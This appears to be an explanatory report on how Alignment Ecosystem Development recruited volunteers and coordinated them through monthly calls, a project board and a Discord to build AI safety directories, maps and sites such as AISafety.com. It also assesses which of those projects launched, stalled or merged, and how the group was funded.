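# How Alignment Ecosystem Development recruited and coordinated volunteer builders for AI safety infrastructure

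## What is Alignment Ecosystem Development, and why did it look for volunteers?

Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) is a small nonprofit and volunteer community that builds websites, directories and datasets for people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. An independent organiser who goes by plex started it, and its earliest dated public traces are from 2022. AED mostly produces tools that help people find a course, local group, funder or job in the field, rather than research. *In-person AI safety communities*, a March 2026 directory page for the website AISafety.com, describes AED in one line as maintaining digital infrastructure for the field and "connecting volunteers with opportunities to contribute".

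"Alignment" in the name refers to the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend for it. "Ecosystem" covers what surrounds the researchers who work on that problem, such as courses, discussion groups, events and grantmakers. People in the field call improving these surroundings field-building. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*, a topic page on a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, divides the work into several jobs: telling new people why AI risk matters, pointing them to the main resources and ideas, teaching them the literature and how to add to it, supporting those who already contribute, and maintaining the funding system. AI safety infrastructure is the part of field-building that can be hosted online, and it needs people to build it and keep it correct.

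### What the infrastructure looks like

A directory of communities is about the simplest example. On 28 October 2022, plex and a co-author announced a public list of groups working on AI safety in the post *aisafety.community*. Such groups had been forming around the world, in cities and online, and the AED team thought a single list would be useful and easy to make, and that nobody had yet made one. Volunteers maintained the list, and readers could submit missing entries through a form. It is meant for people who want to find others in the field but don't know where to look. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs introductory courses, linked to it from its website.

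The second example is a drawn map of the field's organisations, people and resources, which Hamish Doodles (2023) presented in *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*. Hovering over an item shows a short description, and clicking it opens the relevant site. The contents come from a spreadsheet, and anyone who spots a mistake can comment on the spreadsheet, fill in a form or write in a channel on Discord, a group chat service. plex started the project, and an organisation named Nonlinear paid for it with a bounty, a fixed reward for finishing a specified piece of work. One early reader wrote that the map had led them to a list of communities, including several they had never heard of, which is how the makers intended the map to be used.

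AISafety.info is a question-and-answer site for people who want to know why others worry about AI, who have objections, or who are thinking of working on the problem. The site had 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft when its team announced it in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. These answers require more expertise than directory entries, which are either right or wrong and take a minute to check. Explaining why a powerful AI system might resist correction, for example, requires a writer who understands the subject and an editor who can judge that understanding.

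On its 2024 fundraising page, Alignment Ecosystem Development listed ten of its own projects and five partner projects. The ten included a timeline of training programmes and events, a flashcard deck for learning the names of the field's organisations, and a list of web addresses that plex had reserved for future projects. Some were large and public, while others were small enough for one person to build in a few evenings.

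### The people and the partner projects

Most of what follows is about a few people and sites. AISafety.com is a hub for the field, with pages for courses, communities, projects, jobs, events and funders. Its launch post, *AISafety.com*, calls it a "list-of-lists". Søren Elverlin, who founded AI Safety Danmark in 2016 and bought the AISafety.com address a year later, leads the site and paid for part of its development himself. Bryce Robertson, who closed his video agency after the release of GPT-4 in 2023 to work full time on AI safety, now manages the project. Rob Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety and started AISafety.info, which his mostly volunteer team writes and maintains. AI Safety Quest gives newcomers personal guidance and helps them form study and project groups. AED advises it and administers its finances.

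plex's own part is harder to pin down, since the credits differ from page to page. *About us*, a draft page for AISafety.com, has plex down as "Founder, advisor". The same page has Elverlin buying the address in 2017, so the founding in question is probably that of AED. In the launch post for AISafety.com, plex's name stands among some eighteen volunteers, while Elverlin appears as project owner and funder. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as they can, plex has the tagline "Independent, 14+ AI Safety projects" and has named AISafety.com, AISafety.info and AED's volunteer site, alignment.dev, as results of several years of self-funded work. These accounts fit together if one takes plex as a person who starts projects, finds people for them and supports them from the side, and who seldom builds the whole thing alone.

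The boundary between AED and its partners is also unclear. The 2024 fundraising page listed AISafety.com and AISafety.info as partner projects, but AED's general donation page lists them first among its own current key projects. A volunteer who joined through AED could easily end up working for Elverlin or Miles, as AED intended.

### From a private Slack to a public call for builders

In mid-2022, people working on alignment talked to each other in many places, many of which needed an invitation. On 15 June, Gunnar Zarncke (2022) asked LessWrong's readers, in *What are all the AI Alignment and AI Safety Communication Hubs*, to help list these places and explain how one might get in. Zarncke reasoned that hard problems need several people working together, and that the main forums do not suit everyone's language, culture or taste. One respondent knew of channels for participants in two training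 programmes, a mailing list whose entry procedure they preferred not to share, and research groups with private servers whose existence they kept deliberately vague.

plex edited LessWrong's topic page on field-building the same day, some six hours after Zarncke's question went up. The page carries a notice about an invite-only Slack (a workplace chat service) for people working on the alignment ecosystem, and anyone who wanted to join had to message plex with an overview of their involvement. The notice may be older than that edit, which is only the latest one on record there. It lasted, at any rate: LessWrong was still showing it in September 2025.

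A reply to Zarncke, most likely written by plex, announced two more groups for the following couple of weeks. One was for alignment grantmakers, who had to prove that they had directed at least $10,000 towards alignment. The other was for software engineers who wanted to help. Neither was ready for a big announcement, but people who were already convinced could join early. The pairing makes sense, because funders need a space where applicants can't pester them, and engineers with spare evenings need a group that is easy to join and gives them something to do. A network of grantmakers was still among AED's projects in 2024. The engineers' group is harder to trace under its own name, but AED went on to recruit the people it was meant for.

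The name Alignment Ecosystem Development was in public use by 28 October 2022, when the directory of communities came out. AED's donation pages give no founding date, but the best available estimate is that it grew from a private chat group into a named organisation with volunteers between June and October of that year. Its main meeting place also changed. plex came to regard Slack as hostile to open communities, because it hid messages after three months unless a group paid $8.75 per member per month, and led an effort to move such groups to Discord. A volunteer group on Slack would have had to pay that price for every newcomer, including those who visited once and never returned.

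Others were trying similar things in the same months. LessWrong's topic page lists an "AI Safety Field Building Hub", which Vael Gates announced in July 2022 and which offered projects, mentorship and funding. It also lists a November post titled "AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders". AED mostly offered a choice of projects and some company while working on them.

### The case for volunteers

plex's recruiting notice was for software engineers, entrepreneurs, communicators and volunteer organisers. The claim in it was modest in form and very large in content. There were projects of a size that volunteers could manage which "might shift the needle on AI x-risk", that is, on the chance that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. For some of them, a few hours a week of a developer's time would make a difference. AED kept a list of these projects and held monthly calls where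 people could pitch or join one. Nor did a volunteer have to take what was on the list. For an online event, *Introduction to AI Alignment Ecosystem*, plex promised a conversation about projects that people could either join or found.

This was based on plex's advice that people give much less weight to any plan that produces results after the date by which they expect transformative AI. Someone who expects it in seven years and spends six of them in a job of little direct value, building credentials for a post in AI safety, would have one useful year left if the forecast is right. plex advised moving as fast as possible into work that helps now, either research or building and maintaining the infrastructure that lets research go faster in the right direction. A web developer with no background in machine learning could start on infrastructure immediately.

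The strength of this argument depends on the forecast, and plex's was short. While people were discussing 2043 as a possible date, plex thought much earlier dates were a real possibility. Recent results suggested that the supply of training data, not the size of the models, was limiting progress. Programs that write code can get round that limit, because they can produce code, run it against automatic tests, and train on whatever passes. On plex's forecast, six years of training would take up most of the time left, though someone who expected another forty years could reasonably have answered that there was plenty of time for it.

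The notice also promised volunteers a track record "as someone who follows through and builds valuable things". This matters in a young field, where newcomers often have no degree or former employer to vouch for them. A working website with their name in the credits can partly make up for that. Since an abandoned prototype wouldn't, volunteers also have a personal reason to keep working on the project, at least until launch.

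Another reason for working at this scale comes from an argument plex has made only about money. On the Effective Altruism Forum, plex wrote that small donors can think harder about each dollar than large funders can, and can back projects that are too early or too speculative for a grantmaker to accept. Volunteer time seems to work in much the same way. A volunteer can spend four evenings on a directory without writing a grant application, and loses only that time if the directory turns out to be useless.

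The weakest part of plex's case is the assumption that small tasks can be separated from long-term upkeep. Keeping a directory accurate is never finished and earns less credit than building one, so the promise of a track record draws volunteers towards building and away from upkeep. The community directory soon needed upkeep. Its editing permissions failed, and plex repaired them, found that the repair had not worked, wrote to the platform's support staff and considered moving the directory elsewhere before the problem went away. One reader reported an expired invitation link, and another asked for a column to distinguish online groups from those that meet in person. Each request took only minutes to handle, but someone had to be there to read it.

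A commenter asked almost at once how the map's makers planned to resource it in future. Someone replied that Nonlinear's bounty had paid for the work and that they knew of no further plans. AED later took over the maintenance. At AISafety.info, the difficulty was writing the answers. Before the soft launch, the team ran two "Distillation Fellowships", in which a few paid editors spent three months improving and extending them. Writing about another site, on AI safety careers, plex said that volunteers had made some progress but that a full-time contractor would move things much faster.

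AED's designs partly address this difficulty. A public spreadsheet, a suggestion form and a "Suggest listing" button let any reader help with upkeep by suggesting a small change. But someone still has to check and enter the suggestions week after week, and for a long time plex handled much of the coordination. People had to message plex to join the Slack. Students who followed *Student project for engaging with AI alignment* also had to message plex if they wanted an invitation to the community writing Rob Miles's FAQ, or an onboarding call before running a similar project. By the time of the draft *About us* page, AISafety.com had more than thirty volunteers, who tended to join for one project at a time, and a paid core team equivalent to 1.25 full-time staff.

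## How did the board, the calls and the Discord match people to projects?

AED looked for volunteers mostly through short notices on forums people were reading for other reasons. Someone who followed up on a notice could come to a monthly call, read the project board, or join the Discord server and ask around. People with a project idea used the same channels to find somebody to build it.

### Where volunteers heard about AED

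plex's recruiting notice on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum advertised one particular meeting: the third monthly Ecosystem Opportunities call. The notice has no date. The comments that plex wrote around it concern the community directory of October 2022, so it is probably from that autumn, and the calls probably began a couple of months earlier. plex also recommended the calls in passing. In one reply, apparently to someone looking for suitable projects, plex suggested that somebody drop by a call "and see if anything fits the bill".

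plex also replied to a newcomer who had written about what kept them from working on AI safety. One barrier was "But I don't program", and the newcomer suspected that many people rule themselves out because they think they need a computer science degree. plex pointed to the monthly calls, where plex and others could quickly pitch lots of projects, both technical and non-technical. This seems a sensible answer, since listeners can hear what a project needs before deciding whether they are qualified. Nobody in the discussion visibly took up the suggestion. One commenter who shared the worry about coding planned to read through a course curriculum.

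The online event "Introduction to AI Alignment Ecosystem" was on Google Meet, and the announcement linked to alignment.dev for more information. plex warned that it wouldn't be recorded, so anyone interested should try to attend.

AED also sought volunteers through other people's posts. At plex's request, Hamish Doodles had by mid-April 2023 added a line to *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* saying that AED held monthly calls "to collect volunteers". None of the post's EA Forum comments mentions the calls.

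On LessWrong, too, AED included its requests for help in launch announcements. In the October 2022 post about the community directory, plex and a co-author asked readers to add missing groups, a very small task. The team asked for more in the AISafety.com launch post, from around 18 May 2024. It did not accept donations, but invited readers to report problems, make suggestions or volunteer their time. The post's credits also included an invitation to AED's Discord "for discussion and other projects". Two readers replied with detailed comments on the design; one wanted darker text and a menu at the top of the page, and the other disliked the flashing images in the introductory video. Neither offered to join the team, although AISafety.com later sought user feedback, among other things, from volunteers.

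All these notices drew little visible response, but forum comments are a poor measure of the actual response. A reader who decided to help would have gone to a call or the Discord and had no reason to say so under the post.

AED could also reach people who were already looking for something to do through the EA Opportunity Board, a directory of openings for people interested in effective altruism. The board's notice, *Help Improve the AI Alignment Ecosystem by Supporting these Projects (Various Opportunities)*, had tags for software engineering, communication, forecasting, information security and several other skills, and for remote work ranging from internships to independent projects. The directory's staff noted that they didn't maintain AED's list and that it might be incomplete.

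A newer notice with the same title was still up on the EA Opportunities Board on 12 November 2026. It directs people to AISafety.com/projects and gives them a choice of Discord, email or a direct application. The text is labelled as AI-generated. The notice is tagged "Volunteer" and "Full-time", although plex had advertised the projects as needing a few hours a week. Still, people searching for openings can find a directory notice more easily than a forum comment that is more than a week or two old.

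### The monthly call

At an Opportunities call, each pitch lasted about five minutes. To pitch, people filled in an Airtable form and opened a thread in AED's project-ideas channel so that others could discuss the proposal. plex also welcomed ideas that AED could offer to its volunteers, so people could suggest one without committing to carry it out.

The calls took place in EA Gather Town, a virtual office where people move avatars around a map and talk to whoever is nearby. Its organisers had given AED its own area, where plex worked between calls and invited people to drop by for unplanned co-working. Volunteers who had missed a call, or had a question that seemed too minor for a meeting, could find plex there.

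Unlike a list, a call put the person with the project and the possible helper in the same conversation. A developer could ask how much of the code already existed or whether anyone else had signed up. The person pitching could find out within minutes that nobody was interested, or that the idea needed explaining differently. But everyone had to be free at the same time. AED does not seem to have published attendance figures, so the number of listeners who left with a project is unknown.

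The calls were paused by March 2026. In a stored copy dated 29 March 2026, the call is the first entry on *Volunteer projects*, the AISafety.com page that holds the project board. The entry still includes an invitation to "come along", but its status is "Paused", with no reason given. The contact is Bryce Robertson rather than plex, which fits Robertson's description of himself on the EA Forum as leading AED.

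The call and three other entries are missing from a stored copy of *Volunteer projects* dated 25 April 2026, although both copies give 24 March as the date of the last update. Someone had apparently taken the call's entry down. There is no sign that the calls have resumed, and the November 2026 notice on the EA Opportunities Board doesn't mention them.

Without the call, a volunteer usually has to write first, often to a stranger. A commenter on an early version of the project database wrote that the makers of such a tool might spend their time on table filters while users were stuck because "it's scary to send an email to whoever proposed the project".

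### How the board came to AISafety.com

AED had a list of volunteer-sized projects from the time of the early calls. People could read it as a table, including in Coda, an online document and database service. The list's public site was alignment.dev, which AED described on its 2024 fundraising page as the "central hub for connecting potential volunteers to AI safety projects".

The data behind the present board come at least partly from a separate effort. *Idea* (david_reinstein, 2023), posted on 13 January 2023, proposed a database of "quick-win" projects for people in effective altruism. A suitable project would take a trained professional less than a week, or a student a semester at most. One person or a small group could do it without much supervision and put it on a CV. david_reinstein started a prototype on Airtable on 5 March. Joe Rogero, who had had the same idea a few days before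 finding the post, offered to help in May and then took over the database.

Rogero filled the Airtable largely from existing lists of AI safety ideas, so it leaned heavily towards that field, and planned to merge the data with AED's. The merge must have happened within the next sixteen months, because on 4 September 2024 david_reinstein passed on word that the Airtable "still forms the basis" of AED's site. A week later Robertson confirmed that AED was maintaining the AI safety part, which was now at AISafety.com/projects. As far as Robertson knew, nobody was maintaining the rest, which had started in the same table with the same forms.

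The change of address is harder to date exactly. AISafety.com launched in May 2024 with a list of projects adapted from AED's, so the old and new addresses may have overlapped for some months.

The move put the board next to lists of courses, communities and funders, where a newcomer might come across it while looking for something else. However, *New homepage for AI safety resources*, a post about a later redesign, reports that many regular visitors to AISafety.com in its user research knew only one or two of the site's ten resource pages, though they often found the others useful once the team showed them. The redesign made the pages more prominent in the top menu, and the team was considering a chatbot that would direct people according to their goals, skills and location.

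### Reading an entry

Each entry on the board has a name, a description of a few sentences, a contact and a status. The help wanted has no separate field, so volunteers have to look for it in the description. The page does not define the three status labels, but their general meaning is clear from how they are used. "Active" means the project exists and someone is available to answer for it, "Seeking owner" means someone has proposed the idea but nobody has yet taken responsibility for it, and "Paused" means work has stopped.

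"AI safety quotes" is typical of the entries that need an owner. The project is a searchable list of statements by notable people who support AI safety. According to the description, several people who work on communication had suggested it. The description also mentions a similar collection by PauseAI, a campaign group. A volunteer would write to the listed contact, Agustín Covarrubias, look at what PauseAI's collection was missing, and then decide nearly everything else, including who counts as notable, how to check the quotations and where to host them. The description gives no estimate of the hours and no deadline. This is close to ideal for a self-directed person, but someone who wanted a defined task would have little to go on.

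The entry for AI Safety Quest, which gives newcomers personal guidance, suits that second person better. It lists the status as "Active" and says the group wants a webmaster, a social media manager and a volunteer recruiter. A web developer can easily recognise the webmaster job, and would join people who already have a site and a reason to keep it running. The entry lists the organisation as the contact and doesn't name an individual. The volunteer still has to ask how many hours the job takes and who would supervise it.

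AISafety.info was even easier to contribute to in March 2026. The project sought suggestions on its articles, and each article linked to a Google Doc where anyone could make them. A reader could contribute in ten minutes without first arranging anything with the contact.

Some projects that need someone to run them are not labelled "Seeking owner". The Alignment Research Dataset, a regularly updated collection of writing on alignment, is "Active" although it "needs someone to maintain it". Stampede, a chatbot framework intended for Rob Miles's Discord community, is also "Active" but needs a new developer to take over. TRecursive, a set of interactive maps of AI safety research, is "Paused", and its founder, who is short of time, is looking for someone to continue the idea independently. A volunteer who wanted to run a project and looked only under "Seeking owner" would miss all three, which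 come with working code or at least a founder who has tried the idea.

### From an idea to a search for help

A person with an idea could submit it through a form. The form for the Airtable database had questions about the skills required, the organisation that would benefit, any funding or bounty, and the primary contact. One question was about "shovel-readiness", meaning how well the proposer had specified the project, whether the necessary inputs were available, and whether the people it was for wanted it. Most of the answers were optional, so ideas were easy to submit but could be vague.

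*EA and AI Safety Projects*, the Airtable database, keeps suggested projects in a separate table for review before they go onto the list. Another table holds the names of people who suggested a project or agreed to manage one. Volunteers filled in their own form, and their answers went into a table that could link each person to particular projects, fields and skills. An organiser could therefore have compared volunteers with projects and introduced people to each other directly, but it is unclear whether anyone did so regularly. The public page shows only the projects, so in practice volunteers search for a match themselves.

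Some ideas reached the database without their authors submitting them. Rogero copied in suggestions from forum posts by three people, named as Ryan, Akash and Severin. Robertson later wrote to three people with the same names to say he was considering adding their ideas to AISafety.com/projects. He asked whether they would change anything, since some of the posts were by then two or more years old. Copying ideas from posts helps explain why a board can fill up with projects that have no owner, because someone who lists twenty ideas may never have meant to carry out any of them.

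Once an idea was public, its proposer could discuss it in the project-ideas channel and pitch it at the next call. People without access to such a system had to ask wherever they happened to be. Under plex's post about the community directory, one reader shared the start of an inventory of effective altruism inventories and asked whether anyone would "take ownership for maintaining it". This was the same request as "Seeking owner", but few people with spare time would look for it there.

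### What the Discord added

Discord gave volunteers and proposers a place to keep talking after the call ended. People who had not yet chosen a project could also join and follow the discussion before offering anything. A stored copy of AISafety.com's *Communities* page from 2 May 2026 lists AED's server as "Active". The AISafety.com Reading Group, which meets every two weeks to discuss papers and essays, organises through the same server, so members had a reason to come back even when they had no task. The page still lists the older invite-only Slack for people already doing this kind of work, but as "Inactive".

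But much of the project work took place elsewhere. Discussion about developing AISafety.info is on Rob Miles's own server, which has the higher rating of "Very active", and AI Safety Quest has a separate Discord. A volunteer could find either project through AED and then have little further contact with AED. The volunteer loses nothing by this, but it makes it harder for AED to know whether an introduction led to anything.

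### What AED left to the project owners

When david_reinstein proposed the quick-win database, the main worry was that people would add suggestions and show interest but then never go back to it, as had tended to happen with earlier lists. Some readers of those lists may have started projects without the list showing it, so others could not give them feedback and might duplicate their work.

The proposal's remedy was simple project management. Each idea would have a "Principal", someone to manage or advise on it. A volunteer would explain why they wanted the project, and the Principal would endorse one or more people to do it. They would agree on a rough plan, a timeline and a date for reporting back, and the volunteer would record progress in the database. Finding a Principal was hard even in the proposal's own examples. For a survey of Slack and Discord groups, which david_reinstein guessed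 would take 20 to 40 hours, the Principal was listed as "??", with an offer to fill the role only in a "very light-touch" way.

AISafety.com's board kept the contact and status fields from this scheme but has none for the person doing the work, the agreed timeline or the next report. AED reviewed projects before listing them, but a project's owner, if there was one, had to choose among volunteers, set deadlines and notice when someone had stopped communicating. A commenter had urged Rogero early on to track whether anyone ended up doing the projects. The public page doesn't record this.

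AED did some follow-up itself. Under the maintenance schedule Robertson published for AISafety.com, the team reviews the whole project list every three months and asks the owners of active projects for an update every six months. These checks can catch dead links and closed projects, but they help much less when an entry has no owner. Two volunteers could then start building the same thing in the same month and find out only if both had written to the contact first.

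## Which listed projects were finished, and which stalled?

Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) listed fifteen of its own and its partners' projects on its 2024 fundraising page, and twelve eventually opened to the public. AED had built one more but still needed someone to handle its content, and the other two are hard to trace.

The project board is much harder to interpret. As of 24 March 2026, *Volunteer projects* had 38 entries: 18 "Active", 16 "Seeking owner" and 4 "Paused". None of these labels means that a project is finished, and most of the entries are other people's projects.

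### What AED built, supported and advertised

AED did different amounts of work on the ten projects it counted as its own. It built and maintained the directory of communities and the domain index. For the training list, it made only the front end (the part visitors see) and kept the site running. The data came from AI Safety Support, a separate organisation that coached people entering the field. AED also managed an index of local groups, which it had just taken over from Julia Karbing.

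A project described as "built by AED" could still be nearly all one person's work. AED described its flashcard deck that way, but Robertson made it while he had a grant from CEEALAR, a residence in Blackpool, England, for people working on global risks. *Anki deck for learning the main AI safety orgs, projects* announced the deck, which covers 167 organisations, projects and programmes. Each card has a name, logo, short description and link. The data came from AED's field map, and one other person tested the deck before release. Robertson later recalled that the people he told about the idea were generally not very excited. He suspected they distrusted shared decks, which was partly why he spent so much time on the design.

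The five partner projects had their own leaders. AED had helped start AI Safety Quest, but it described EA Gather Town, the virtual office where AED held its calls, only as a partner.

AED mostly used the 2026 board to advertise other groups' projects. None of its own ten projects from 2024 has an entry there, although one of them, alignment.dev, was the board's earlier home. Four of the five partner projects have entries, as does AED's monthly call. Most of the other entries have no obvious connection to AED beyond the listing, so if one of those projects closed, that would be poor evidence about AED's ability to finish things. For example, Givewiki, a crowdsourced charity evaluator, wanted help with marketing, and Third Opinion, a nonprofit, wanted people to run its social media. Another entry is for a campaign to make governments stop large AI training runs until alignment is solved.

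### What became of the 2024 list

Fundraising pages tend to feature successes, and most of the fifteen projects on AED's page already existed when AED wrote it. The fairest test of whether AED finished its projects is therefore the four that were still unfinished: AISafety.com, a course on agent foundations, AI Safety Events and AI Safety Careers.

Three of the listed projects were finished. AISafety.com launched in May 2024, and by spring 2026 its *Self-study* page listed the agent foundations course with AED as its creator. AI Safety Events also became a working website, which its makers mention in *New weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training*. Only AI Safety Careers shows no sign of having launched.

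In the table, "merged" means that AISafety.com took over a project's contents or published a new version of them.

| Project | AED's part in 2024 | Latest evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field map | Incubated and maintained it | New version on AISafety.com, April 2025 | Merged |
| AI Safety Training | Built the front end and maintained it | Listings and newsletter combined with AI Safety Events | Merged |
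| AI Safety Communities | Built and maintained it | Adapted for AISafety.com, May 2024 | Merged |
| AI Safety Careers | Built it | Unlaunched in 2024, no sign of a launch since | Unlaunched |
| Grantmakers for AI Alignment | Listed it as its own | A funding platform uses its web address, 2026 | Unknown |
| EA Domains | Built and maintained it | On the field map, March 2026 | Launched |
| alignment.dev | Ran it | Project list adapted for AISafety.com, May 2024 | Merged |
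| Agent foundations course | Produced it | On AISafety.com's self-study page, spring 2026 | Launched |
| Flashcard deck | Built and maintained it | On the field map, March 2026 | Launched |
| AI Safety Fundamentals Local Groups | Had just taken over its management | No later news | Unknown |
| AISafety.com | Partner | New pages added in 2026 | Launched |
| AISafety.info | Partner | "Active" on the board, March 2026 | Launched |
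| AI Safety Events | Partner | Listings and newsletter combined with AI Safety Training | Merged |
| AI Safety Quest | Incubated, advised and gave fiscal support | "Active" on the board, March 2026 | Launched |
| EA Gather Town | Partner | "Active" on the board, March 2026 | Launched |

The training list probably changed hands and form more than any of the others. AI Safety Support first kept it as an internal document for its free career coaching calls, then published it in or before April 2023 with the post *Announcing aisafety.training*. The post asked for someone who could reliably spend a few hours a week reading announcements and entering corrections, and directed anyone interested to AED's Discord, where the work took place.

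AI Safety Support later shut down, as its organiser confirmed in *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, but the list continued. Its newsletter and the one from AI Safety Events merged into a weekly email, *AI Safety Events & Training*, covering new events, new training programmes, changed dates and open calls. The same team made a combined page on AISafety.com. The email's feed still worked in June 2026, with AISafety.com as its publisher.

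The field map was finished by ordinary standards in 2023, but the team later rebuilt it. Robertson (2025) announced the new version on 15 April in *Map of AI Safety v2*. The original had become a popular reference tool, and user feedback had convinced the team that it was worth improving. The new map sorts its listings into 16 categories and includes a searchable list of the same data below. Robertson thanked four contributors, including plex.

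The grantmakers' network is the hardest of the fifteen projects to trace. In 2024 AED listed the network's web address as grantmaking.ai. By 2026 that address hosted a public database where donors can look up AI safety projects and read reviewers' opinions of them. Anton Makiievskyi started and funded the platform, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, posted on 29 June 2026. Matt Brooks led the programming and Melissa Samworth designed the interface. Samworth also designed AISafety.com, and Brooks is the contact for an entry on AED's board, so the two groups overlap. But neither that post nor the earlier *We’re building grantmaking.ai* mentions AED or plex. AED reserves addresses for future projects, so it may have passed this one on. It is unclear whether the original network still exists.

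### How AISafety.com was finished

AISafety.com is the clearest case of a project that volunteers helped to complete. According to its launch post, *AISafety.com*, Elverlin owned and funded the site, Melissa Samworth designed it and programmed the front end, someone using the name nemo led the back-end programming, and Bryce Robertson was responsible for the resources and quality assurance. The post lists another eighteen people only as volunteers.

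That is a long list for a website on what the team called a shoestring budget, but the team divided the work sensibly. Somebody could make decisions, somebody else checked the work, and the eighteen could each contribute a little without having to keep the whole project going.

The team also had much less to write because it could reuse existing material. It adapted the field map and the lists of communities, projects, events and training programmes from AED's earlier work, and took the list of funders from another list that AED maintained. The jobs came from the board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, which also let the team adapt its introductory video. Peter Hozák's reading guide came from AISafety.info. AED's small directories were therefore useful even if few people visited them separately, because they gave the new hub content to publish on its first day.

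At launch, the team asked readers to give a "brutally honest" estimate of how likely they were to use the site within a year, and to say what would make them more likely to use it.

Work continued after the launch. Robertson's forum profile shows that he announced a page of advisers who offer free calls and a page of newsletters, books and podcasts, and then the redesigned homepage in about November 2025. In about May 2026, he announced a page of resources for people starting or running an AI safety organisation. Between these announcements, he replied to other people's announcements, saying he had added their course, office or event to the site. One was Deep Dive, an AI policy course, which was on the self-study page in spring 2026.

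The team overhauled the listings of events and training programmes in about August 2026. *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* describes the old page as little more than a set of embedded database tables. The team gave events and training separate pages, partly reversing an earlier merger. The new pages include more information on entry requirements and costs or stipends, and there is now a list of recurring programmes, which users had long requested. The same post invited designers, developers, product managers and people with outreach skills to a volunteer weekend in Blackpool from 17 to 20 September.

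There is less evidence that people used the projects than that volunteers worked on them. The best evidence of use comes from AI Safety Quest, whose guides talk to newcomers one at a time. Responding to the redesign, someone there wrote that AISafety.com was the resource the guides shared most often, and that a walk through the site could fill about a third of their calls. AI Safety Quest is a partner of AED, so it has reason to speak well of the site, but its guides do need to find something useful to send people.

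### Why AI Safety Careers did not launch

AI Safety Careers was supposed to give new researchers an overview of the organisations working on AI's existential risks. Ryan Kidd, a co-founder of the research training programme MATS, had asked for it. AED built the site, but in 2024 it still needed someone to handle the content. Vael Gates, who had announced a field-building hub of their own in 2022, had recently shown interest, but it is unclear what came of that.

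Alignment Ecosystem Development's general donation page still described AI Safety Careers as unlaunched in June 2026. This is weak evidence because the page was evidently out of date. It also described AISafety.com as being rebuilt, two years after that site's launch. AI Safety Careers may have been dropped, or it may have launched without an announcement that is easy to find.

The comparison with AISafety.com suggests why the site stalled where it did. AISafety.com could take its jobs from an existing board, and the training list began with a database that AI Safety Support already used. A developer can finish the pages of an employer guide for new researchers without knowing the employers, but writing the guide takes more judgment than compiling those lists. Someone has to understand what each organisation does, decide what a beginner needs to know about it, and revise the entry when the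 organisation changes direction.

AISafety.com has also made the missing site less necessary. Prospective researchers can now use its map to find organisations, its jobs page to find openings and its list of advisers to find someone to talk to. These pages are not quite the guide Kidd requested, but they probably reduce the incentive to complete it.

### Why the board's labels mislead

The label "Active" covers projects at very different stages. AISafety.com, online since 2024, has it, and so do two entries for news feeds. AI Safety Feed, run by Brooks, already gathers posts and research from several sources and uses AI to summarise them and rate their novelty. Unified AI Safety feed, under John Beshir, was evidently unfinished, as it was looking for programmers and designers to help build a personalised feed "better and sooner".

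Reading What We Can, a 20-day reading challenge on AI safety, is another finished project. AISafety.com's self-study page credits it to Apart Research, a research group. The board still lists it as "Active" and seeking volunteers to improve it. This makes sense because a reading list can always be expanded, but volunteers can't tell from the label alone that people can already use the challenge.

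AlignmentSearch is listed as "Active", but its entry has no request for help and doesn't indicate whether anybody still works on the original program. The program answers questions in conversation using the Alignment Research Dataset, a collection of alignment writing, and its contact is a group called AI Alignment McGill. It seems to have served its purpose, since Rob Miles's volunteers used it as a foundation for Stampy, the chatbot they build and maintain.

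The dataset is still in use. In a comment on *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, plex said that AISafety.info's chatbot runs on the dataset "we maintain". Yet the board asks for a maintainer. The group may have been keeping the dataset going while it looked for someone to take over. Maintenance matters because the chatbot will miss new research if nobody keeps adding to the dataset.

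The "Paused" label is no more consistent. It covers four entries, one of which is AED's call. Another, Politicians on AI Safety, is a website on candidates' policies that was still seeking help with programming and research. The third, a proposed service for transcribing researchers' conversations, seems to be an idea that nobody had started. The fourth is TRecursive, the set of maps whose founder was short of time. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven’t seen*, a list of suggestions for the field, mentions TRecursive's maps beside AI Safety Feed as existing tools, so a paused project can still be of some use.

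The number of entries without owners depends partly on how many ideas people shared, so the 16 on the board are not a count of failures. Seven list the Center for Existential Safety as their contact, four list Robertson, and the other five have one contact each. If the Center had not shared its ideas, the board would have had nine entries without owners, but no project would have gone better or worse.

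The Center's seven proposals also vary greatly in size. One is a website where the public would rank memes about AI and other existential risks, and a capable developer could probably make a first version in a few evenings. Another is a worldwide network of off-grid places to live and work that could withstand a global catastrophe, which would require land, money, and probably years of work. The remaining five include a test of how well people understand AI risk and a calculator based on existing models of it. All seven are still proposals that nobody has taken up, and there is no evidence that anyone started one and abandoned it.

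Entries can also disappear with no record of their outcome. *Volunteer projects* had 34 entries in the copy from late April 2026: 17 "Active", 14 "Seeking owner" and 3 "Paused". The meme ranking, Third Opinion and a proposed travel fund for people in poorer countries were no longer listed, and neither was the call. The travel fund might have found a backer, or its proposer might have lost interest. The field map has what *Map of AI Safety v2* calls a "graveyard", where visitors can look up discontinued projects. The board has nothing similar, so a volunteer who had the idea for one of the missing projects next year would have no easy way to find out that someone had already tried it.

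## What limited the volunteer model, and what did the organisers change?

AED's organisers wanted to pay people for work that volunteers were doing slowly. Volunteers had made some progress on the content for AI Safety Careers, but plex wanted a full-time contractor for it. In a comment on Manifund, a site where people raise money for charitable projects, plex suggested sponsoring an editor at AISafety.info, because anything the editor wrote would automatically appear on both AISafety.info and AI Safety Careers.

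With its 2024 fundraiser, AED wanted to move some of its volunteers into full-time roles so that it could expand its work significantly.

### How AED paid for its work

Alignment Ecosystem Development described itself on the fundraising page as primarily self-funded for most of its history. Neither that page nor plex's mention of several self-funded years includes an amount.

The first large grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future. Longterm Wiki's grants database entry, *1-year stipend to continue building and maintaining key digital infrastructure*, dates it to October 2023. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues put the amount at $99,330 in the fund's report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024. Of this, $66,000 was for a year of stipends for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time workers, or $52,800 per full-time worker. The rest was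 for web addresses, software and other expenses. Robertson was already working full time as a volunteer and wanted a paid role.

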